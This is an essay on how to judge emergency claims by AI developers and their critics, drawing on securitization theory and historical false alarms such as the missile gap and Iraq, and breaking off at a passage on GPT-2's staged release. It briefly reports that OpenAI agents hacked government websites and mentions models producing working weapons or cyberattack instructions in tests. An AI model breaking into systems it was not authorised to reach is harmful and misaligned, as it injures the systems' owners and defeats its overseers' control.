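# Is AI urgency a pretext? How to judge emergency claims by AI developers and their critics

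## What the charge of pretext says, and the four questions inside it

Arguments from emergency are common in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, warn of catastrophes, such as a future system escaping human control or helping a terrorist make a weapon. Others, mostly officials, warn that the United States might lose a race, usually with China, if it stopped to write rules. Critics of both reply that the emergency is a pretext, a cover for something the speaker wanted anyway. Anyone who has to judge this dispute, such as a legislator voting on a bill, needs to know what the critics allege and what evidence would bear on it.

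A typical exchange took place over one week in September 2026. On the 23rd, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the United Nations Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Both men asked governments to set safeguards. Within days, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, accused the top companies of building a wall around their market and "using the safety as the reason" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. In response, Anthropic said it had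 called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Rolfes and Trump made different accusations. Trump denied the danger, while Rolfes left open whether it was real. Rolfes's complaint would hold even if the warning were entirely true, because a company can use a true warning to justify barriers as easily as a false one.

### Urgency claims and exemptions

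An *urgency claim* is a statement that a danger or rivalry is so pressing that governments or companies must shorten, suspend or replace normal procedure. A *pretext* is a stated reason that is not the speaker's actual reason for seeking a measure. The stated reason may still be true. An *exemption* is the specific release from scrutiny or law that a speaker hopes to get by making an urgency claim.

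An exemption weakens *public accountability*, the duty to explain decisions to people outside the organisation who can check them and impose consequences. Checking alone is not enough. Amodei has compared outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

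The two kinds of urgency, catastrophe and race, are usually used to support opposite policies. Amodei and Altman cited catastrophe to argue for new safeguards. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global governance. But companies also cite the race to explain why none of them can slow down alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", but also asked it to reject the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race". In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn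 UN against unilateral AI control*, he attributes the race to the companies' own choices. So a listener can accept one of a speaker's urgency claims and reject another.

Critics suspect the speakers of seeking exemptions, the most direct of which is secrecy. Leicht warns in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that once AI counts as a matter of national security, officials can claim that outside experts have no insight into the real, secret capabilities, and can remove decisions about risks and benefits from public accountability. Critics also suspect the speakers of seeking freedom from regulation, which in the United States often means preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter.

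The third thing sought is protection of incumbents. This may take the form of immunity from antitrust law for companies that agree to slow down together, or of rules that a giant can afford and a start-up cannot. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, had such rules in mind when he called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry or its largest firms instead of the public. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports the remark. The word "exemption" fits costly rules only loosely, because they shield large firms from competition but release nobody from the law. Not every speaker wants all three things; Amodei, for example, opposes broad preemption, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

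### Securitization theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out a theory of how issues become emergencies. *Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to the United States and lists its parts: a speaker, a thing under threat (the "referent object"), the threat itself, an audience that accepts or rejects the claim, and an extraordinary measure.

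The process begins when a speaker makes a "securitizing move", asserting that something will not survive unless somebody acts at once and sets the usual rules aside. The audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the issue leaves ordinary politics and officials can deal with it quickly, without the normal rules of policy making. Buzan and his colleagues treat the move as a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Their examples, quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, include making a promise and naming a ship.

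At the Security Council, the speakers were two chief executives, the thing under threat was humanity, and the audience was fifteen governments. The audience split, with Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, saying the companies "are right", while Kratsios refused. There were no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace. In the theory's terms, the executives had made a securitizing move but had not completed a securitization.

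Their measure may also not have been very extraordinary. Amodei asked the Council for common standards for testing AI models, which is close to what regulators do in other industries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat talk from risk talk. Threat talk describes direct harm to something valued, typically from an identifiable enemy, and is used to justify secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Risk talk describes conditions that could lead to harm and is used to justify precaution and safety margins. They coded twenty-five texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. The code "regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat" overall, which explains only part of this ninefold gap. The sample is small and the counts don't measure motive.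 Still, they give a listener some reason to check whether a speaker who names an enemy is also asking for secrecy or freedom from constraints.

The theory's founders study how audiences come to accept threats, but they deliberately do not ask whether the threats are real. In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd quotes them as saying that they "do not try to peek behind this". Floyd adds that they also ignore the speaker's intentions, so an analyst who asks why somebody raised the alarm can only repeat the reasons the speaker gave. Calling something a securitization therefore does not debunk it. A government that persuades citizens to accept a quarantine during a lethal epidemic has securitized a real threat.

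Many people who use the theory have forgotten this. In *Symposium introduction*, Ian Loader, a criminologist who answered Floyd, observes that studies of securitization, like studies of moral panics, tend to assume, without support, that the alarm is inflated. He calls this habit "critique by insinuation". Much of the talk about pretexts in AI has the same weakness.

Floyd's solution is to infer intention from who benefits. Where a government's practice matches its rhetoric, she concludes that it meant to protect what it said it would. Where they don't match and the speaker benefits, for instance by keeping its funding, she calls the securitization "agent-benefiting". Her example is environmental security under President Clinton, where she finds that practice did not follow the rhetoric and that the administration benefited rather than the American people. The inference is useful but can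 be wrong, because practice can also fall short when the money runs out or a legislature blocks the policy, and in those cases the speaker may have been sincere.

In later work, Floyd sets out five conditions for emergency measures to be morally permissible: the threat is objectively real, what it threatens deserves protection, the speaker sincerely intends to protect it, the expected good exceeds the expected harm, and the measure has better prospects than less harmful alternatives. She gives the first condition priority because without a real threat none of the others can hold, even in principle.

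### Four questions

Floyd's conditions come close to the list that a judge of AI urgency claims needs. A person who says "the emergency is a pretext" may be answering any of these:

1. Is the danger real?
2. Does the speaker believe that it is?
3. Does the exemption follow from the danger?
4. Who gains if the audience grants the exemption?

Each question needs different evidence. Test results and incidents are evidence about the danger, while old letters, private messages and expensive decisions are evidence about what the speaker believes. Whether an exemption follows depends on whether it would reduce the danger and whether a milder measure would work as well, and depends little on the speaker's character. An analyst can estimate the gain using economics, without knowing what anyone thinks.

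Even the question about the danger is ambiguous, because people use the word "safety" when they have different dangers in mind. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster around "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The nearest words were "health" and "security" in the European Union, "robustness" and "reliability" in the United States, and "stability" and "evaluation" in China. Two officials who both call AI safety urgent may therefore be worried about different things.

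An answer to one of the four questions is easily mistaken for an answer to all of them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists three versions of the accusation: that the companies warn of danger to advertise their products, to distract the public from nearer harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three clearly false. His evidence includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. It also includes a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who then had no job in technology, discussed strategy on the risks of superintelligence.

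The 2013 document is good evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, since he can hardly have invented it to protect a company that did not yet exist. The survey is some evidence that the danger is real, although it records opinions. But neither shows whether any particular exemption is justified, and Anthropic could still gain from a rule that its chief executive has sincerely wanted for years. Alexander addresses the question of Anthropic's gain separately, arguing that the alleged plots would be very bad business.

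Several of Amodei's critics do not accuse him of lying, so proof of his sincerity would not answer their objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that the concern is genuine but asks why the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

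The invented cases below all use the same claim, to make the combinations easier to see. In each case, a developer asks to keep its safety tests secret, saying that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Danger real? | Speaker believes it? | Does secrecy follow? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The test records contain working instructions, and publication would put them in the amateur's hands. |
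| Yes | Yes | No | The developer rightly fears misuse, but what it withholds is the number of failed tests, which would help nobody build anything. |
| No | Yes | No | An honest safety team misreads a test. The model's instructions would fail in any laboratory. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Executives think the danger is nonsense and cite it to hide their methods from competitors. The instructions turn out to work. |
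| No | No | No | Executives know that the instructions fail and cite them anyway. |

The developer gains the same thing in every row, because secrecy hides its methods from competitors whatever the facts about the weapon. Knowing that the developer gains therefore doesn't help us distinguish one row from another, and is only a reason to look harder. Checking only for sincerity would work no better, because a listener would trust the honest team that misread its test and dismiss the cynical executives whose model is dangerous. On Floyd's account, the Clinton case is close to that of the cynical executives, since Floyd herself regards a functioning natural environment as necessary to human well-being.

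### What a bad motive proves

Rejecting a statement because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A financial interest in AI doesn't make a statement false, because people with such interests contradict each other about whether the danger is serious, and a claim and its denial can't both be false. Amodei runs an AI company and says the danger is serious. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also runs an AI company, worth $3 billion by Alexander's account, and says he is not worried. Trump, who speaks of a hoax, has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*.

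Motive does matter when the listener has nothing to go on but the speaker's word. A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet had there been no danger. In terms of probability, its weight is the ratio

P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning | no danger),

and the listener multiplies the odds he held beforehand by that ratio. Take some made-up numbers. A listener starts with a 20% probability that a danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested expert would warn in 80% of cases where such a danger is real and in 10% of cases where it is not. The ratio is 8, the odds become 2 to 1, and the listener should now think the danger about 67% likely. A company that profits from alarm might warn in 90% of the real cases and 60% of the unreal ones. The ratio is then 1.5, and the same listener gets only to 27%. If the company would issue the warning whatever the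 facts, the ratio is 1 and he stays at 20%.

Proof of a bad motive takes a listener back to what he thought about the danger before the company spoke. It would lower his estimate of the danger further only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was present, and a critic would have to show that separately.

A speaker's possible gain is a reason to discount unsupported testimony, but not claims that outsiders can check. In September, Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Because the disclosure came from Transluce, nobody had to consider what OpenAI might gain by making it.

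### Mixed motives and the word "genuine"

Real speakers seldom fit neatly into the table's "yes" or "no". Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks that commercial considerations matter a great deal to companies that spend huge sums and face ever cheaper competitors. He may well be right on both counts.

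But "genuine" can mean that the speaker believes in the danger, or that this belief is what moves the speaker to ask for the exemption. The charge of pretext is about what moves the speaker, which two hypothetical questions can clarify. Would the company still want the exemption if the danger remained but the commercial gain vanished? Would it want the exemption if the gain remained but the danger vanished? A company that would want it only when there was a gain is using a pretext, even if it believes in the danger. If the company would want it in both cases, it has two sufficient reasons, and neither can be singled out as the real one. Nobody can run these experiments, but a company's commercial position sometimes changes while the danger stays the same, and what the company does then is worth watching.

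Karpf applies a rough version of the test when he remarks that Amodei is not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The remark is somewhat persuasive, but a founder who believed that the world needs a careful company leading AI development would also want the money a listing would raise.

Developers may also deceive themselves. People tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more strictly than welcome ones, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning, and so they can come to hold a convenient belief sincerely. One possible example is Amodei's view that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. Zvi argues that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to raise the industry's standards. The strategy requires the danger to be great enough to call for a responsible developer but small enough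 for that developer to carry on. Amodei's belief may still be correct. Altman told the Security Council that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else". This danger applies to sincere believers as much as to cynics, and perhaps more.

Campaigners also have convenient beliefs. Leicht notes that safety advocates may favour the language of national security because Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial technology but more interest in making a strategic one reliable.

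A self-deceived person's sincere statement is no better as evidence than a lie, because both speakers would have said the same thing whatever the facts were. Sincerity adds weight to testimony only when the speaker's beliefs follow the evidence. The long dispute over whether AI executives "really mean it" therefore deserves less attention than newspapers give it.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to begin with emergencies that governments manufactured in the past, and with what exposed them, because they show which signs to look for. The next question is whether the danger is real, since an emergency measure is unjustified without one. If the urgency claim is about catastrophe, this is hard to judge because the developer usually holds the evidence. If it is about a race, one has to ask how close the rival is and whether regulation would really mean losing the lead. What a speaker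 stands to gain or lose should come before conduct, because nobody can tell whether an act was a sacrifice without knowing this. One can then compare what a company says with what it does. After that comes the question of whether the exemption fits the emergency. A legislator's vote should depend mostly on the answer, because an honest speaker can propose the wrong remedy for a real danger. Whoever alleges a pretext should then face the same checks on their evidence, gains and conduct.

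## How manufactured emergencies worked in politics, and what exposed them

Governments have sometimes obtained money, secrecy or permission to fight by warning of a danger that turned out to be small or nonexistent. Four American cases can help people judge AI companies, because declassified papers now let anyone compare what insiders knew with what they told the public. In at least two of them, the emergency seems to have begun as an honest mistake.

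### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies came to expect hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s, against a few dozen American ones. The fear, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, was that a surprise attack might destroy too many American bombers on the ground for the United States to retaliate in strength. Senator John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" against the Eisenhower administration in his 1960 presidential campaign.

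Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, set the projections of February 1960 beside the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force projection | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

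The claim led to more funding rather than an exemption in the strict sense. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) reports that Congress approved two additions to the defence budget within months of Kennedy's inauguration, raising it by more than 15%.

Insiders did not know how many missiles the Soviets had, but they had reasons for doubt. An expert panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met in August, it learned of only 15 and concluded that the Soviets were not rushing. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites without confirming one operational missile outside the test range. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

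The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed the whole Soviet Union, and Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that any unphotographed area could be said to contain missiles. In September 1961 the other agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force's intelligence chief held out for about 50. His reasons, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), included the claim that Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Kaplan describes a similar problem from 1956, when the agencies predicted 500 Soviet bombers. After CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not build them, the forecast changed to 500 missiles.

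The Air Force stood to gain bombers and missiles of its own from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest estimates, though even these were too high. Parkinson and Potter observe that the many dissents in the 1960 estimate suited each service's short-term interests. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, attributes part of the confusion to how the numbers were understood. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he writes that the agencies had projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, while the public heard how many they *would*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have.

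Outsiders could check very little of this, because the photographs and estimates were secret. Kennedy knew about the dispute from a CIA briefing in July 1960, but Day thinks he could legitimately side with the Air Force while the uncertainty lasted. The uncertainty ended in 1961, when new spy satellites photographed the launch sites and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his Western handlers that the gap was a hoax. A newspaper columnist leaked the September estimate within four days, so exposure took just under four years in all.

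Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the administration still asked for the extra money and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. One of the hypothetical tests for a pretext is whether the speaker would still want the measure if the danger vanished. In this case much of the danger did vanish, and the administration still wanted the missiles. Kennedy may have had other reasons for building them, but they were not the reason he had given voters. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly taped, McNamara later blamed the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

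### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, and President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes that night. On 7 August Congress authorised him to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression, with no votes against in the House and two in the Senate. Johnson's aides had drafted a resolution of this kind months earlier. Johnson and his successor fought much of the Vietnam War under the authority Congress had granted, without a declaration of war.

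The second attack never happened. Within hours of reporting it, the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the supposed torpedoes looked doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Congress voted without seeing his cable. McNamara also assured senators that the Navy had nothing to do with South Vietnamese raids on the nearby coast, though the United States was secretly directing them.

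Members of Congress could have asked for the ships' messages and waited a week for them. One senator, Wayne Morse, had a tip from inside the Pentagon and argued that the United States had provoked the North, but few colleagues listened. Serious doubts did not reach a Senate hearing until 1968, four years later. The fullest account came from Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He concluded that the agency had withheld most of the relevant intercepts, and that these would have shown that there was no attack. He thought that analysts had first misread the messages honestly and that colleagues had then covered up the error. The agency kept his study classified until 2005, and it took until then, forty-one years after the reported attack, for the intercepts to become public.

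### *United States v. Reynolds*, 1953

A B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, and claimed that disclosure would harm national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three without reading the report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted that the country was in "a time of vigorous preparation for national defense". The decision exempted the government from the ordinary duty to produce evidence in court, and became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which later governments have used to keep evidence out of many cases.

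In 2000, after the families had waited about half a century to see the report, the daughter of one of the dead engineers found it for sale on the internet. The Air Force had declassified it. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case as a fraud. A federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might truthfully have meant that details of the bomber itself were sensitive. So nobody has proved bad faith. But the officers who held the report knew that it embarrassed the Air Force, and a judge who read it could have seen within an hour how little of it was secret.

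### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

From the summer of 2002, the Bush administration argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, would soon have nuclear ones, and might give them to terrorists. In October, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to let the president go to war. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) is the leading study of how the argument succeeded. *Threat inflation* means describing a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence available to the speaker supports. Kaufmann reports that Bush's senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001, before they started campaigning on weapons. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that they had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on".

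The nuclear claim was the most frightening and the easiest to check. Officials said Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium for a bomb. Intelligence analysts at the State Department had already concluded that the tubes were not for nuclear use. The administration published parts of an intelligence estimate that supported its case, but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

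Outsiders found the same weaknesses before the war. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noted that the tubes had a coating that suited rockets but not centrifuges, and that Iraq had ordered 120,000 of them, far more than enrichment would need. Papers that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger included one signed by a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had visited 141 sites and found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for chemical and biological weapons, said he didn't think they had existed.

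The nuclear claim had failed its checks early enough to affect the decision on war. Kaufmann asked why that made so little difference, since many political scientists believe that open debate in a democracy weeds out false arguments for war. He attributes it mainly to features of American government that existed before Bush and remained after him.

One is *control of intelligence*, since only the White House can see all the secret evidence and choose which parts to release. Critics who have read only the published part of an estimate cannot quote dissents in the rest. Officials who have read those dissents risk their careers by leaking them, and most of the leaks about Iraq came after the invasion.

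The *authority of office* makes this worse. A president's claim is news even when the evidence for it is poor, and critics spend their time answering it. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52% to 36% that they would trust the administration over the international inspectors. When the IAEA contradicted Vice President Dick Cheney, he simply said that its director was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing things in Iraq, though its record was better than that of its alarmist critics.

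The *independent checks* were also weak. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and by Kaufmann's account none questioned the nuclear claims. In two weeks of network television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted about Iraq were American officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed scepticism. Reporters like to build a controversy around prominent opponents, but the Democrats provided few because the party was split and afraid of looking weak.

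The administration also shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans directly, which had seemed a minor matter before the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Most experts had agreed that the United States could contain Iraq's ambitions against its neighbours, and officials did not try very hard to refute them. Many people who had favoured containment then changed sides. Kaufmann admits that a single case cannot show how often debate fails in this way.

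### How much was honest error?

Other scholars doubt that manipulation explains as much as Kaufmann thinks. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argued that political pressure did little to produce the mistaken estimates on Iraq. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Saddam had banned weapons. He had possessed them before and had obstructed inspectors for years, so hidden weapons were the most likely explanation of his behaviour. Jervis faulted the analysts for being far too confident. There is even less reason to suspect the CIA of dishonesty over the missile gap, since its analysts did much to disprove it. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but the declassified papers mostly support that judgment.

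Kaufmann sees a sign of threat inflation when a speaker takes the worst view of several unrelated questions at once, because some honest errors should understate the threat. That is a good test if the errors are independent. But an analyst who wrongly assumes that Saddam is hiding something will, in good faith, misread the tubes, the trucks and the missing paperwork in the same direction.

I think the two accounts fit together if we separate the analysts from the politicians who quoted them. The analysts may have made an honest error in believing that Iraq probably had chemical weapons. But Bush overstated the certainty of that judgment in September 2002, when he told the public as a fact that Iraq possessed them. At the time, the Pentagon's own intelligence agency was reporting that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling them.

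Another objection to learning from cases like these is that they are famous because the alarm was false, and a list of false alarms will make any alarm look suspicious. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap had created a myth that the United States constantly exaggerated the Soviet threat. He wrote that the supposed gap lasted about three years, and that the United States then underestimated Soviet missile deployments for far longer.

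### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From November 2021, American officials warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. In early December they told reporters that Moscow was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. On 3 February 2022 a State Department spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, Price offered only his own statement, and Lee replied that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Many people in Europe shared Lee's doubts. French intelligence was also doubtful, but because it thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm.

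On 17 February Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that he expected Russia to invent a provocation, hold theatrical emergency meetings of its leaders, and then attack with missiles, cyberattacks and tanks, with Kyiv among the targets. He acknowledged that earlier American intelligence had been wrong and said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia proved him wrong again. Four days later Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his security council, and the invasion began on 24 February.

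Blinken had named a place, a sequence of events and a period of days, so people would soon see whether he was right. Anyone could look at commercial satellite photographs of the Russian troops. The administration was also asking for less than Bush had. President Biden wanted sanctions, weapons and allied unity, and he had already ruled out sending American soldiers to fight in Ukraine, so a false alarm would have embarrassed him without starting a war.

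False warnings can be specific too. The claim about the aluminium tubes was specific enough for inspectors to refute, but in 2003 officials kept repeating it. The Ukraine warnings were also imperfect. The fake film Price warned about never appeared, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether exposure stopped it or the report was mistaken. American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Listeners can check a specific prediction, but they still have to look at the result.

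### Warning signs

None of the signs below proves a pretext, and each has an innocent explanation that a fair judge should rule out first.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker publishes the alarming evidence and withholds the dissents | Iraq: forty caveats and dissents | The dissents might reveal secret sources |
| "Could" turns into "will" | Missile gap: production capacity became a forecast | Military planners have to prepare for bad cases |
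| The claim survives whatever the evidence shows | Missile gap: 500 bombers became 500 missiles | The enemy really is hiding something |
| The speaker wanted the measure before the emergency | Tonkin: the draft resolution. Iraq: regime change | Sensible people prepare for dangers they foresee |
| The speaker refuses or cuts short a cheap independent check | *Reynolds*: the private reading by a judge. Iraq: the inspections | There is no time, or the checker might leak |
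| The measure continues after the danger has gone | Missile gap: the build-up | The measure has other merits |

I think a refusal to let others check the claim deserves the most weight, because listeners can see it at the time and an honest speaker can avoid it more easily than the other signs. Most of the others became clear only when someone opened an archive or leaked a document. Secrecy alone counts for less, since the Biden administration also hid its sources.

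### Where the comparison with AI companies weakens

Kaufmann's point about controlling the evidence applies to AI companies, but less strongly than to governments. A developer can keep its unreleased models and internal test results secret and bind its staff with confidentiality agreements. But it cannot classify a document or prosecute an employee for espionage, its chief executive lacks a president's authority, and rival companies and independent researchers can test the models it sells. The point applies fully to officials who say that secret intelligence shows China catching up, which is the same kind of claim as the missile gap.

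The companies also build the thing they warn about, whereas the Air Force did not make Soviet missiles and Bush did not run Iraq's laboratories. A developer that calls its own product dangerous partly accuses itself and invites the reply that it could stop. It also knows more about the product than any outsider does. *Reynolds* is the closest of the four cases here, because the Air Force held the evidence about its own aircraft and secrecy hid its own carelessness. Anyone judging a developer's claims should look for exaggeration, as in the Iraq case, and also for understatement, as when a company talks freely about the dangers of AI in general but says little about its own failed safety tests.

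Finally, much of the danger from AI lies in the future. In 1961, analysts could count Soviet missiles in satellite photographs, but nobody can observe whether a system that hasn't been built will escape human control. If the catastrophe never comes, those who warned of it can say their precautions worked, and sceptics can say there was never any danger.

Forecasts can still be accurate. The September 1961 estimate also predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and they had 91. The analysts did much better than before because they could now see launch sites under construction and knew that a site took about two years to finish. A warning about future AI is likewise easier to judge when the speaker names the steps that would have to come first and says which of them outsiders could already observe.

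## Checking the danger when the developer holds the evidence

Outsiders usually need the developer's help to find out whether a frontier model is dangerous. The developer has the model before anyone else, chooses most of the tests, and keeps the logs of what the model did. Outsiders who suspect that a warning is exaggerated, or that the company is hiding something worse, cannot repeat the tests or read the logs to check.

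A developer can have good reasons to refuse access to its evidence. The record of a successful cyberattack in a laboratory may show others how to carry out a real one. But the same record may also contain trade secrets and describe the staff's mistakes, and a company that wants to hide the mistakes can cite the risk of a real attack. It therefore helps to consider each kind of information separately before judging the refusal.

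### Sorting what the company withholds

Companies withhold some information because it would help an attacker, some because it would help a competitor, and some because it would embarrass them. Each kind should go to a different group of people.

| Effect of publication | Examples | Proper recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an attacker | Instructions that work; unrepaired flaws in other people's software | An independent evaluator with secure premises, and the owner of the flawed software |
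| Helps a competitor | Model size, training methods, sources of data | A regulator bound by confidentiality |
| Embarrasses the company | Number of failed safety tests, missed warnings, the date on which staff discovered an incident | The public |

In American civil lawsuits, a party that withholds documents as privileged must list them with a description and a reason, without revealing their contents. A legislator can start by asking a developer for a similar list of its tests and incidents. For each entry, the developer should explain what the information would let a reader do that he could not do already. "Security" is too vague an answer, but an expert can check the claim that a criminal could use a certain flaw to enter a hospital's network.

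Most documents contain information suited to different readers, so the developer should divide them. A report on a weapons test might contain the instructions the model produced, the method the company used to train it to refuse, and the number of times it complied anyway. The instructions should go only to the evaluator, the method to the regulator, and the number to everyone. Each secret also needs an end date, because owners repair flaws and training methods become obsolete.

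Someone other than the developer must settle the doubtful cases. A company might argue that publishing even a count of failures would help criminals choose which safeguard to attack. That may be true of a detailed breakdown, and an evaluator who has read the report can decide whether a total would be safe to publish. Developers also worry that outside access endangers their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the nuclear and aviation industries also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can still get access to their systems.

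If a company will not show its evidence even to an evaluator who must keep it confidential, fear of attackers and competitors does not explain the refusal very well. But an outsider still cannot tell what the company is hiding. Its test results may be too weak to support the alarm, or bad enough to frighten customers.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI made an early attempt at partial secrecy with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. In February 2019, OpenAI therefore released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

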